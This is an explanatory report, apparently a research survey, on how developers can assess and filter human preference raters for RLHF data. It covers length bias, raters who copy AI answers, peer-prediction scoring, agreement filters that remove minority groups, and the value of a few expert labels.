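In the original pairs, the size of the length gap hardly mattered. Lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, so they may have responded to which document was longer rather than by how much. Bias may not explain the whole drop, since longer analysis can be more useful.

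Other preference data shows the same tendency to varying degrees. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examined answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer, and answers that won more often tended to score worse on safety. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a much smaller difference, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But RLHF can greatly amplify even a slight preference for length, according to research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs.

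The evidence on confident tone is weaker. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public website for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident replies may win votes without containing better information. It adds that a reply's opening words and how fast it appears may also affect votes. These biases are plausible, but the project did not measure them. The earlier finding that evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained with RLHF suggests that persuasive writing can mislead people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

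Presentation order is easier to control. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, three people compared each pair of answers, with the intended winner in a random position. The AI judges showed a position bias, but the people did not. If raters do tend to choose the left-hand answer, a developer can keep this from becoming a shared error by shuffling the order separately for each rater. Two people who always click left will agree on every comparison if they see the same order, but only half the time if their orders are shuffled independently. Shuffling can't remove the influence of a reply's opening words, because every rater reads the same reply.

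Fatigue and stress could also affect many raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who work under prolonged strain may start to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a reply. The overall chance of choosing it then rises by 3 points, however many raters the developer hires.

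A reward model would learn this as a gap of 0.12 between two otherwise equal replies. The effect on the finished model depends on the penalty that keeps it near its starting point. In the standard formula, the odds of the favoured reply grow by a factor of e^(gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, that factor is e^1.2, or about 3.3.

Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the workforce provides as much information as

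1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. They propose checking whether raters' choices drift during a session, and whether many raters change at the same time.

The evidence of time pressure is more direct. In a survey by the American union CWA, more than half of the data workers who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Raters who have to hurry will probably rely more on obvious cues such as length, so a deadline that applies to everyone would bias their ratings in the same direction.

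### Confidence follows the popular answer

If agreement can't identify the careful rater, one alternative is to give more weight to confident raters, as AISI's research agenda proposes. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) shows that this works only when most people are right.

Koriat asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included comparisons that most people get wrong. Participants worked alone and reported how confident they were. Koriat then grouped them into pairs and, for each question, took the more confident member's answer. The table compares the accuracy of this rule with that of the pair's better member.

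| Questions | Better member of the pair | More confident member on each question |
|---|---|---|
| Most people were right | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Most people were wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% |

On the questions that most people got wrong, taking the less confident member's answer would have been better, at 31.9%. A developer without an answer key can't switch to that rule, because they don't know which questions these are.

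Koriat proposes that people sample considerations from memory and feel confident when most of them support the same answer. Because people share much of their knowledge, the popular answer tends to feel right even when it is wrong. For example, when two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

In the length example, the raters who wrongly choose the longer answer would therefore probably be more confident than the careful rater who rejects it. This could also explain why the AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed more often on judgments they felt strongly confident about.

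### Raters who know how to score well

The raters so far have been honest. If they learn that agreement determines who gets work, the careful rater has a reason to stop being careful. By choosing the longer answer every time, without reading either one, that rater could raise their agreement with the other three from 61% to 87%, higher than anyone else's. Their accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

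In *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a bandit algorithm for raters who inflate their scores to be chosen more often. It adds B/n to each rater's usual confidence bonus, where n is the number of tasks the rater has done and B is the most any rater can add to their total score by cheating. The extra bonus gives honest raters enough chances to show their quality.

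This limits the damage if B is small, but the limit on regret grows in proportion to B. The rater who always chooses the longer answer gains about 0.26 points per comparison, which adds up to 256 points over 1,000 comparisons and keeps growing. Dong and colleagues also assume that the best raters never cheat and that the developer knows B.

Raters can also collude. They might share answers in a group chat, or one person might control several accounts. Suppose one person uses three accounts to give the same random answers, and two honest raters are each 80% accurate. Each of the three accounts agrees with the other four accounts 75% of the time on average, while each honest rater agrees with the others about 55% of the time. Ranking by agreement would put the three random accounts at the top.

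AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified European accounts on AI-training platforms. The platforms pay more in Europe than in poorer countries, so buyers probably want better pay rather than a way to manipulate agreement scores. But if people can buy verified accounts, an identity check doesn't guarantee that two accounts belong to two people.

Scoring by agreement does catch some dishonest raters. One contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told the news site 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). If most other raters are honest, someone who does this will have a low agreement score.

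### Answers copied from an AI

Copying an AI's choice is an easy way to agree with other raters, especially if they copy the same AI. Cox reports that companies working for OpenAI have fired multiple contractors for using AI on the job. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. Internal instructions call AI detectors unreliable and forbid reviewers to use them. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. A preference comparison may be a single click, so reviewers can examine only the rater's speed and pattern of choices.

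Some raters start using AI because they want to avoid mistakes. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* recounts interviews that AI trainers gave to New Scientist. One trainer first used a chatbot to check that her work followed the guidelines, and later ran everything through one. Another had used AI against the rules before he was promoted to a job catching others who did so. He relied on a tool that took screenshots at random times, some of which showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

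These interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from AI, and 14 of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants recruited through the website Prolific said they used AI for open-ended questions. These figures are for written answers, so the rate for preference comparisons could be higher or lower.

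AI can also influence raters who make the final decision themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, some saw an AI's suggested labels before choosing their own. They often accepted the suggestions, which moved the overall results towards the AI's. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. If a developer shows all raters the same AI suggestions, agreement and confidence could therefore rise without any improvement in accuracy.

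### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Peer prediction, introduced in 2005, is a family of scoring rules designed to reward honest effort without an answer key. The rules reward a rater for answers that help predict other raters' answers, rather than just counting matches. The original version required the developer to know how raters' answers were related, but later versions estimate this from answers to many questions.

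Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on one of these versions, called the correlated agreement mechanism. For two-way choices, it gives a rater a bonus for matching another rater on the same comparison and subtracts a penalty if the rater's answer matches the other rater's answer to a different comparison:

score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement on different comparisons

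Two raters who always click left agree every time, whether they are judging the same comparison or different ones, so they score zero. Random guessers also score zero on average. A rater earns a positive score only if their answers vary with other raters' answers from one comparison to the next.

To deal with copying, Zhang and colleagues add a second step, in which the developer identifies something raters could copy, such as an AI's choices. The penalty then comes only from comparisons on which the AI made the same choice. A rater who copies the AI gives the same answer to all of these, so the bonus and penalty should roughly cancel out.

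The length example shows the effects each rule can have. In this example, the conditioned version uses the position of the longer answer instead of an AI's choice. The first two rows describe the original four raters. In each of the other two rows, the careful rater has adopted a shortcut. The developer shuffles the order of the answers, so choices on different comparisons match half the time by chance.

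| Rater | Accuracy | Average agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, conditioned on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours length | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always clicks left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary correlated agreement detects the person who always clicks left, but it doesn't correct the honest shared error. The raters who favour length still score twice as high as the careful one. The person who always picks the longer answer gets the highest score, because the position of that answer varies between comparisons. The three linked accounts that give identical random answers would do well for the same reason.

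Conditioning on length gives the person who copies length a score of zero and ranks the careful rater first. But the careful rater's lead over the length-favouring ones is so small that all four would have to judge about 700 comparisons before it reached twice its standard error. The developer also has to know which cue to condition on. If the raters shared a preference for confident wording, conditioning on length wouldn't correct for it.

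Zhang and colleagues tested the AI version on MultiPref by replacing some of the human raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of raters copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer in the dataset. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

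| Scoring rule | Average | Level it fell to or below in a tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene model | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, conditioned on GPT-4's choices | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In the worst trials, the first three rules tended to rank cheaters above the original raters. The conditioned rule was much more dependable, although the Dawid–Skene model often did better when no cheaters copied AI. The developer may not need AI answers to every comparison, since answers to half were usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

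The test favoured the conditioned rule because the simulated cheaters and the developer both used GPT-4. When they used different AI models, conditioning often left much of the agreement that came from copying. The five models that Zhang and colleagues tried all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resemble human raters more closely. The guarantee for realistic conditions covers only simple cheating, in which a rater copies or guesses on some comparisons and answers honestly on the rest. A rater who forms an opinion and then blends it with the AI's answer may still gain from cheating.

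The rule can also be unfair to good raters. If an AI always chose correctly, a perfect rater would always match it and score zero, just like someone who copied it. Conditioning on AI answers is therefore useful only where people know or want something the AI's choices don't capture.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

In Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, each rater says which answer is better and predicts what percentage of other raters will choose each one. An answer scores higher if it turns out to be more common than the raters predicted, and raters get a separate reward for accurate predictions.

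Suppose one AI reply fluently names Sydney as Australia's capital, and a plainer reply correctly names Canberra. Sixty percent of raters prefer the Sydney reply and predict that 80% of raters will choose it. The other 40% know the answer is Canberra, but they also know that many people think it is Sydney, so they predict that 75% will choose the Sydney reply. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

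| Preferred reply | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 78% | −0.26 |
| Canberra | 40% | 22% | +0.60 |

Raters who chose Canberra get the higher score, even though they are in the minority. Prelec and colleagues later developed the "surprisingly popular" rule, which uses the same comparison to select an answer rather than to score raters. It would select Canberra because more people preferred that reply than the group had predicted.

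Bayesian truth serum discourages guessing the popular answer because it rewards an answer for being more common than the group predicted, not simply for being common. It assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. A rater should therefore expect their honest answer to be the one that will be more common than the group predicted. This reasoning assumes that everyone else is honest, so it doesn't rule out collusion.

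Either rule can correct an honest shared error, but only if enough raters know the right answer and realise that most people will get it wrong. Suppose the raters who know the capital is Canberra think the answer is obvious and predict that only 20% will choose Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. Sydney's actual share of 60% is higher, so the "surprisingly popular" rule would choose the wrong reply. In the length example, the careful rater's predictions would help only if that rater knew the others favoured length.

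The rule also assumes that one answer is correct. If 40% of raters preferred a bubbly tone when the group had predicted 22%, the rule would pick the bubbly reply, even though the gap would show only that the group had underestimated how many people like that tone.

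## Whose judgments are removed

Raters who like a bubbly tone will often disagree with a majority who don't, however carefully they read the replies. An agreement score treats those disagreements like careless mistakes. If a minority taste is common in one group, such as an age group or the supporters of a political party, filtering by that score can remove much of the group from the data.

### Equal care, unequal scores

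Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. The groups have opposite preferences on a quarter of comparisons and agree on the rest. Each rater reports their own view correctly 90% of the time, and raters' mistakes are independent.

Two members of the same group agree when both report correctly or both make a mistake, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comparisons. Members of different groups also agree 82% of the time where the groups share a view. Where the groups' views differ, they agree only if exactly one makes a mistake, which happens 18% of the time. Overall, members of different groups agree on 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 66% of comparisons.

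A rater's expected agreement with the whole pool depends on how many of the others belong to the same group:

- larger group: 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.79
- smaller group: 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.69

A cut-off of 0.75 removes everyone in the smaller group, because even a member who never made a mistake would score only 0.74. A member of the larger group could pass with 85% of their answers correct. Group size causes the whole difference. If the groups were equally large, members of both would score 0.74.

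| Rater (how often they report their own view correctly) | Agreement with larger group | Agreement with smaller group | Agreement with whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (90%) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Smaller group (90%) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Larger group (77%) | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Clicks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A careful member of the smaller group gets the same overall score as a member of the larger group who misreports their own view nearly a quarter of the time.

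After the cut, average agreement rises from 0.77 to 0.82, although the remaining raters are no more careful than those removed. On the comparisons that divide the groups, the share of answers favouring the larger group's choice rises from 74% to 90%. A reward model that fits those shares with the Bradley–Terry formula would put the reward gap between the two outputs at 2.2 instead of 1.0.

Weighting raters instead of removing them has a similar but milder effect. If enough people judge each comparison, the consensus matches the larger group's preference, and the Dawid–Skene model would estimate the larger group's accuracy at about 90% and the smaller group's at about 70%. With the usual log-odds weights, a vote from the smaller group would then count about two fifths as much as one from the larger group.

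*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that developers can get high agreement scores only by removing raters or labels that diverge. That is too strong, since detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' experiment without removing anybody. But both methods raise the agreement score, and removing people is quicker than writing good guidelines.

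### Which raters score low in practice

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how closely individual raters agreed with the majority label. They could compare raters by background in one dataset, in which 1,481 people judged whether texts were positive or negative. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The averages for moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38) did not differ significantly, nor did those for men and women.

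Scores varied much more within each racial group (standard deviation about 0.26) than between groups, but a small gap in averages can still matter at a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve, removing everyone below 0.15 would exclude about 15% of White raters and 21% of Black raters. The evidence for the gap is not strong. The published test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters listed for the dataset, so the significance level is hard to check.

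In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) used CrowdTruth to filter raters. CrowdTruth gives each rater a score from 0 to 1 based on agreement with the other raters and with the combined label. Disagreement lowers the score less on ambiguous items. The researchers removed everyone who scored below 0.1 from two datasets. One contained toxicity ratings of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and the other contained judgments of whether comments on US news channels' YouTube videos were offensive.

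| Political leaning | Toxicity: raters | Toxicity: removed | YouTube: raters | YouTube: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 232 | 12 (5.2%) | 262 | 9 (3.4%) |
| Democrat | 352 | 3 (0.9%) | 247 | 8 (3.2%) |
| Independent | 219 | 2 (0.9%) | 217 | 8 (3.7%) |

If politics had nothing to do with which 17 raters were removed from the toxicity data, about five of them would have been Republicans. Twelve or more would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The removal rate for Republicans was about six times the rate for everyone else, but with only 17 cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17. The filter removed the three groups at almost equal rates from the YouTube data, so the toxicity result doesn't show that agreement filters generally remove Republicans.

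It also does not show why the 12 scored so low. In the two-group example, members of the smaller group agree with one another as often as members of the larger group do. But the Republicans in the toxicity data agreed with one another less than Democrats or Independents did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. After the filter removed 12 of them, their alpha rose to 0.31, the highest of the three groups. The 12 therefore seem to have disagreed with other Republicans too. They may have been careless, or Republicans may have been divided among themselves. Each rater judged only about 20 comments, alongside at most four others, so some may have scored low because the others who rated the same comments had unusual views.

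Pandita and colleagues found that nearly all their measures of agreement rose after filtering. They note that this was expected, because CrowdTruth scores raters by agreement. The rise is therefore not evidence that the remaining labels are better.

### Filtering by consistency instead

A developer could check each rater's consistency instead of comparing raters with one another. In the two-group example, if everyone judged the same comparisons twice and their mistakes were independent each time, members of both groups would match their own earlier answers 82% of the time. A consistency filter would therefore treat the groups equally.

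Filtering raters by self-consistency can change the majority label, even when the measure doesn't use agreement with other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters in the PluriHarms data at the median of such a measure. The less consistent half judged content about 13 points less harmful on average, on a 100-point scale. In the paper's headline result, removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

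An appendix describes the simulation behind the flips. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as "harmful". Panels from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label than panels from the whole pool on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is about 11% and the combined 28 is almost 19%. The headline figure may therefore combine both halves, in which case removing the less consistent raters alone had a smaller effect.

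The researchers measured consistency by sorting prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This differs from asking people the same question twice. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a plan to stalk a person 90 may be judging well, even though the two scores are far apart within one theme. A strict rater who gives nearly every prompt in a theme close to 100 has little room to vary, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the measure itself.

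This filter would remove a more permissive view of harm rather than a recognisable demographic group, because raters' backgrounds barely predicted their consistency. No answer key shows whether that view was mistaken, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing it would improve a reward model.

### The case for filtering

Careless raters also disagree with others, and keeping their judgments wastes money and distorts the results. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets whose creators had classed 15% and 19% of participants as spammers. If 19% of the judgments in a $30,000 dataset were random, the developer would have spent $5,700 on them, and a response preferred in 90% of the careful judgments would appear to be preferred in about 82% overall.

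Filters based on agreement are a common way to find spammers, but Fleisig and colleagues found that they often remove genuine dissenters instead. The researchers tested these filters on two datasets. One contained ratings of harmful language from 123 people, who all judged the same 350 items. The other was a survey in which 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers scored everyone with average kappa, with CrowdTruth and with MACE, a relative of the Dawid–Skene model that estimates how often each person answers without regard to the item. They then removed the lowest scorers, a few at a time, and checked how many were spammers.

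On the harmful-language data, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth quickly became worse than removing nobody. On the survey data, no method beat removing nobody, and all eventually pushed the average answers away from those of the genuine participants, so the researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters.

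The filters failed partly because they targeted random clicking. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always chooses the most common answer can agree with others more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. When the researchers added artificial spammers to the data, all three methods did well at detecting those who answered at random, but only MACE caught those who always gave the most common answer, and only in the harmful-language data.

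These results come from rating scales and opinion questions. In preference comparisons, people who always click left are easier to detect, because researchers can shuffle the order of the outputs. In the two-group example, such a person would score 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.60 would remove them and keep both groups, given enough shared comparisons.

The evidence is also limited because Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two suitable. Even in these two, the spammer labels came from manual checks, attention tests and other signals, any of which can be wrong. The researchers suggest that filters should use more than the pattern of answers, such as the time people spend on each item and test questions with known answers. Such questions are fair only if both groups accept the answers. Drawing them from comparisons on which the majority agrees strongly could again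 remove raters for disagreeing with the majority.

### Scoring raters within groups

A developer who knows each rater's group can compare raters only with others in the same group. In the two-group example, careful raters in both groups would then score 0.82. The member of the larger group who is 77% reliable would score 0.72, so a cut-off of 0.75 would remove that person and keep the smaller group.

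The statistical model in *NUTMEG* applies this idea without a fixed cut-off. It assumes that each item has one correct answer per group, and that a rater either gives their group's answer or responds out of personal habit, such as usually saying "yes". It estimates the correct answers and each rater's competence together.

The researchers tested the model on 150 artificial raters, split 80 to 20 between two groups, with five answers for each of 500 items. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one correct answer for everyone. The simulation was built on the model's assumption that all members of a group share one view, so it shows what is possible when that assumption holds.

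Small groups make this approach expensive. With five raters chosen at random for each comparison, about a third of comparisons would include nobody from a group that makes up 20% of the pool. In another simulation, five answers per item were enough to recover a group's views with 92% accuracy when the group made up 30% of raters. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 answers. At $3 a judgment, the cost of one comparison would rise from $15 to more than $45. A developer could save money by assigning members of small groups to each comparison instead of hiring more raters at random.

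The results on real data were mixed. The researchers trained language models to predict how people of different ages, races, genders and education levels would rate texts. For politeness, training on the model's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes or individual answers. Even majority votes beat individual answers, which supports removing some noise. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

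Group labels require the developer to collect and protect personal data, and the labels may not match the real divisions, as the weak link between raters' traits and harm ratings in PluriHarms suggests. The researchers mention grouping raters by their answers instead, but didn't test it. Raters who share an error, such as a preference for length, would then form a group and score well within it. Raters who disagree with their own group would still score badly.

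### Quotas and juries

A quota sets how many raters from each group must remain after filtering. For example, a developer could remove the lowest-scoring 4% of each group instead of the lowest-scoring 4% overall. This limits how many raters any group can lose, but it may still remove dissenters before careless raters within each group.

A quota also does little if the developer takes a majority vote. Suppose every comparison goes to four members of the larger group and one member of the smaller. On comparisons that divide the groups, the majority label would match the larger group's view 95% of the time. If the five raters were drawn at random from the pool, it would match 89% of the time, because some panels would include several members of the smaller group. The quota preserves the smaller group's views only if the developer keeps the individual answers.

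Quotas appear to be rare. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality. In five, the creators balanced their annotators by a characteristic such as gender or political ideology. In three, they excluded annotators who were inconsistent with the others. They gave no information about annotators' backgrounds for 45 datasets, so nobody else could check whether a filter had affected one group more than another. The review shows that quotas are practical, but not that they lead to better models.

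Recruiting every group costs money, so Pandita and colleagues studied whether members of one group could predict another's answers. In the YouTube data, Independents were better than Democrats at predicting what Republicans would find offensive, but the alpha between the Independents' most common predictions and the Republicans' most common answers was only 0.35. They also warn that outsiders may miss coded insults that the targeted group would recognise. They consider it an open question how many raters a developer needs from each group.

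Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose the mix of raters after collecting the data. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item.
2. Decide how many seats on a jury each group should have.
3. Fill the seats with raters drawn at random from those groups, predict each one's verdict and average the verdicts.
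4. Repeat the draw many times and take the median of the averages.

In the two-group example, a ten-seat jury with eight members from the larger group would give that group's choice an average of 74% support on comparisons where the groups disagree, while a jury with five members from each group would give it 50%. The developer has to defend the allocation of seats openly, which fits Coyne's authority model. However, the jurors' votes are predictions, and the jurors themselves have not seen the new item.

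Munir and colleagues report that changing who was on the jury altered 14% of outcomes in a toxicity task. This is evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it can't show which jury was right. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to predict their judgments. Careless raters remain a problem because the model would predict their answers too.

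### Keeping every rater and modelling each one

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps all the raters and corrects for how each one uses a rating scale. One person may give most replies between 60 and 80, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 100. A shared reward model first scores each reply, and PEBS then converts that score into a prediction of the person's rating:

predicted rating = slope × reward-model score + offset

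Each rater has their own slope and offset. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls them towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

variation between raters / (variation between raters + uncertainty of the rater's estimate)

where both quantities are variances. Suppose a new rater's offset appears to be 20 points above average, but the uncertainty is three times the variation between raters. The weight is 1/4, so PEBS uses an offset 5 points above average. With 12 times as many ratings, the uncertainty would fall to a twelfth, the weight would be 0.8, and the offset would be 16 points above average if the estimate stayed the same.

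PEBS reduced the typical error in predicting a person's ratings on PRISM from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%), compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.7%. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, which correct for some people giving higher ratings than others. This correction alone reduced the error by 7.5%.

PEBS wouldn't restore the smaller group's preferences in the two-group example. If a rater's slope is positive, the reply with the higher reward-model score always gets the higher predicted rating. The model therefore ordered 68.3% of PRISM pairs correctly both with and without the correction. A negative slope could represent someone who reverses every preference, but not a group that differs on a quarter of comparisons. Raj reports that relabelling the training pairs with corrected scores and retraining raised pair accuracy by 9 points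 on one language model and 13 on another, although the smaller gain comes from a single training run.

The method needs numerical ratings. On MultiPref, where raters chose between replies, the gain was only about 0.5%. It also needs about five ratings from each person before it beats the shared slope and offset, and with three it did worse. Predictions became less accurate for 28% of raters. The method moves raters with few ratings furthest towards the average, so if they come mostly from an underrepresented group, it will understate that group's differences. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to a decision.

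Keeping everyone also means the developer keeps paying careless raters, and PEBS can't reliably identify them. Someone who rates at random will have a slope near zero because their ratings don't follow the reward model's scores, but so will a careful rater whose tastes have little in common with the pool's.

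## What a small number of expert labels can add

The three-rater formula, the Dawid–Skene model and peer prediction all rely on an assumption about how raters make mistakes. Research on unsupervised sensor selection shows why they need one. Two pools of raters can give exactly the same answers even when a different rater is best in each. Collecting more ratings won't tell such pools apart, but a few dozen expert labels often will.

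### What disagreement leaves open

*Sequential Learning without Feedback* (Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama, 2016) is about a sequence of tests, such as airport scanners or medical tests, ordered from the cheapest and least accurate to the most expensive and most accurate. For each case, the system decides which test to stop at, pays for every test up to that point and relies on the last result. It sees whether the tests disagree but never learns which was right. The aim is to find the stopping point with the lowest combined cost of testing and mistakes.

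The same problem arises if a senior rater can review a junior rater's choices. Suppose a review costs $1, the developer values a correct label at $10 more than a wrong one, and the two raters disagree on 20 of 100 comparisons. The following two situations would look identical to the developer.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 80 |
| Only the senior rater right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the junior rater right | 2 | 8 |
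| Junior rater's accuracy | 82% | 88% |
| Senior rater's accuracy | 98% | 92% |
| Value of a review | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Best policy | Pay for reviews | Use the junior rater alone |

Every recorded answer can be the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the answers must make the same choice in both. The wrong choice costs 60 cents per comparison in either case, for as long as the project runs. Hanawal and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm can learn the best source only if the sources' answers alone determine which one it is.

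They also show exactly what is missing. For an earlier source and a later one,

gain in accuracy = disagreement rate − 2 × (share of cases where the earlier is right and the later wrong)

The gain is 0.20 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.16 in Case 1 and 0.20 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.04 in Case 2. The developer can observe only the disagreement rate.

One way to fill the gap is to assume strong dominance, which means that whenever a source is right, every later source is right too. The unknown term is then zero, and the disagreement rate equals the gain in accuracy. Weak dominance allows later sources to make some new mistakes, but it requires that moving from the best source to any later one costs more than their disagreement rate multiplied by the value of a correct label. In the example, that product is 20% × $10 = $2 and a review costs $1, so Case 2 violates the condition. Case 1 satisfies it because no source comes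 after the best one. An algorithm that assumes weak dominance would pay for reviews in both cases and lose money in Case 2.

*Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection* (Verma, Hanawal and colleagues, 2019) corrected the original definition, which had allowed the two amounts to be equal. Under the corrected condition, the regret of the paper's algorithm over T cases grows roughly as T^(2/3), or as √T under strong dominance. The paper also shows that the problems satisfying weak dominance are not contained in any larger learnable class.

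Strong dominance held only loosely in the medical data that Hanawal and colleagues examined. On diabetes records, a cheap set of measurements gave the wrong diagnosis 32% of the time and a fuller set 23%. The cheap set was right and the fuller set wrong in 6.5% of cases, which the researchers considered small. But together, these figures imply that the two sets disagreed on 22% of cases, while the fuller set reduced the error rate by only 9 percentage points. Using the disagreement rate to estimate that reduction would have overstated it by a factor of about 2.4.

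Verma and colleagues list crowd workers among the possible applications. Their method suits a chain of reviewers reasonably well, since a senior rater can see everything the junior rater saw, just as the fuller diabetes test included the cheap measurements. It suits a pool of peers badly because, if raters all earn the same, switching between them costs nothing. Weak dominance can then hold only if the best rater comes last in the order, and the developer would have to know who that was. In the length example, the careful rater disagrees with each length-favouring rater on 38.6% of comparisons but is only 11 points more accurate, and the disagreement rate doesn't show which of them is better.

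### What 50 or 200 labels can distinguish

Twenty expert labels on disputed comparisons would usually distinguish Case 1 from Case 2. The senior rater is right in 90% of disputes in Case 1 and 60% in Case 2. If the developer pays for reviews only when the expert labels agree with the senior rater on at least 16 of the 20 comparisons, the chance of a wrong decision is about 5% in either case.

Raters who are closer in accuracy need more labels. The careful rater in the length example is 80% accurate and the length-favouring ones 69%. If an expert checks n randomly chosen comparisons for each, the standard error of the difference is

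√(0.80 × 0.20 / n + 0.69 × 0.31 / n)

| Expert labels per rater | Standard error | 95% interval around a difference of 11 points | Chance that the worse rater scores at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 points | −6 to 28 | About 1 in 8 |
| 200 | 4.3 points | 3 to 19 | About 1 in 150 |

The calculation assumes that the two samples are independent and that the expert is always right. If the expert is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the raters' mistakes, the measured gap shrinks to about 9 points, and it takes about 350 labels to match the precision of 200 perfect ones. An expert who also favours longer responses could reverse the ranking.

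One set of 200 expert labels can serve the whole pool if every rater judges the same comparisons. The raters' time would then be the main expense, since 100 raters at $3 a judgment would cost $60,000, while the expert labels at $30 each would cost $6,000.

Expert labels can also be used to estimate how often one model's replies are better than another's, a number that can affect every rater's score. In *Users as Annotators*, chatbot users compare replies from two language models, and the method infers each user's attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model. Suppose one user chooses model A 60% of the time. The user could be fully attentive, with A better on 60% of prompts, or attentive on only a fifth of them and choosing at random on the rest, with A always better. The choices fit both explanations equally well. The paper suggests having experts label a few tens of comparisons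 to estimate how often A is better.

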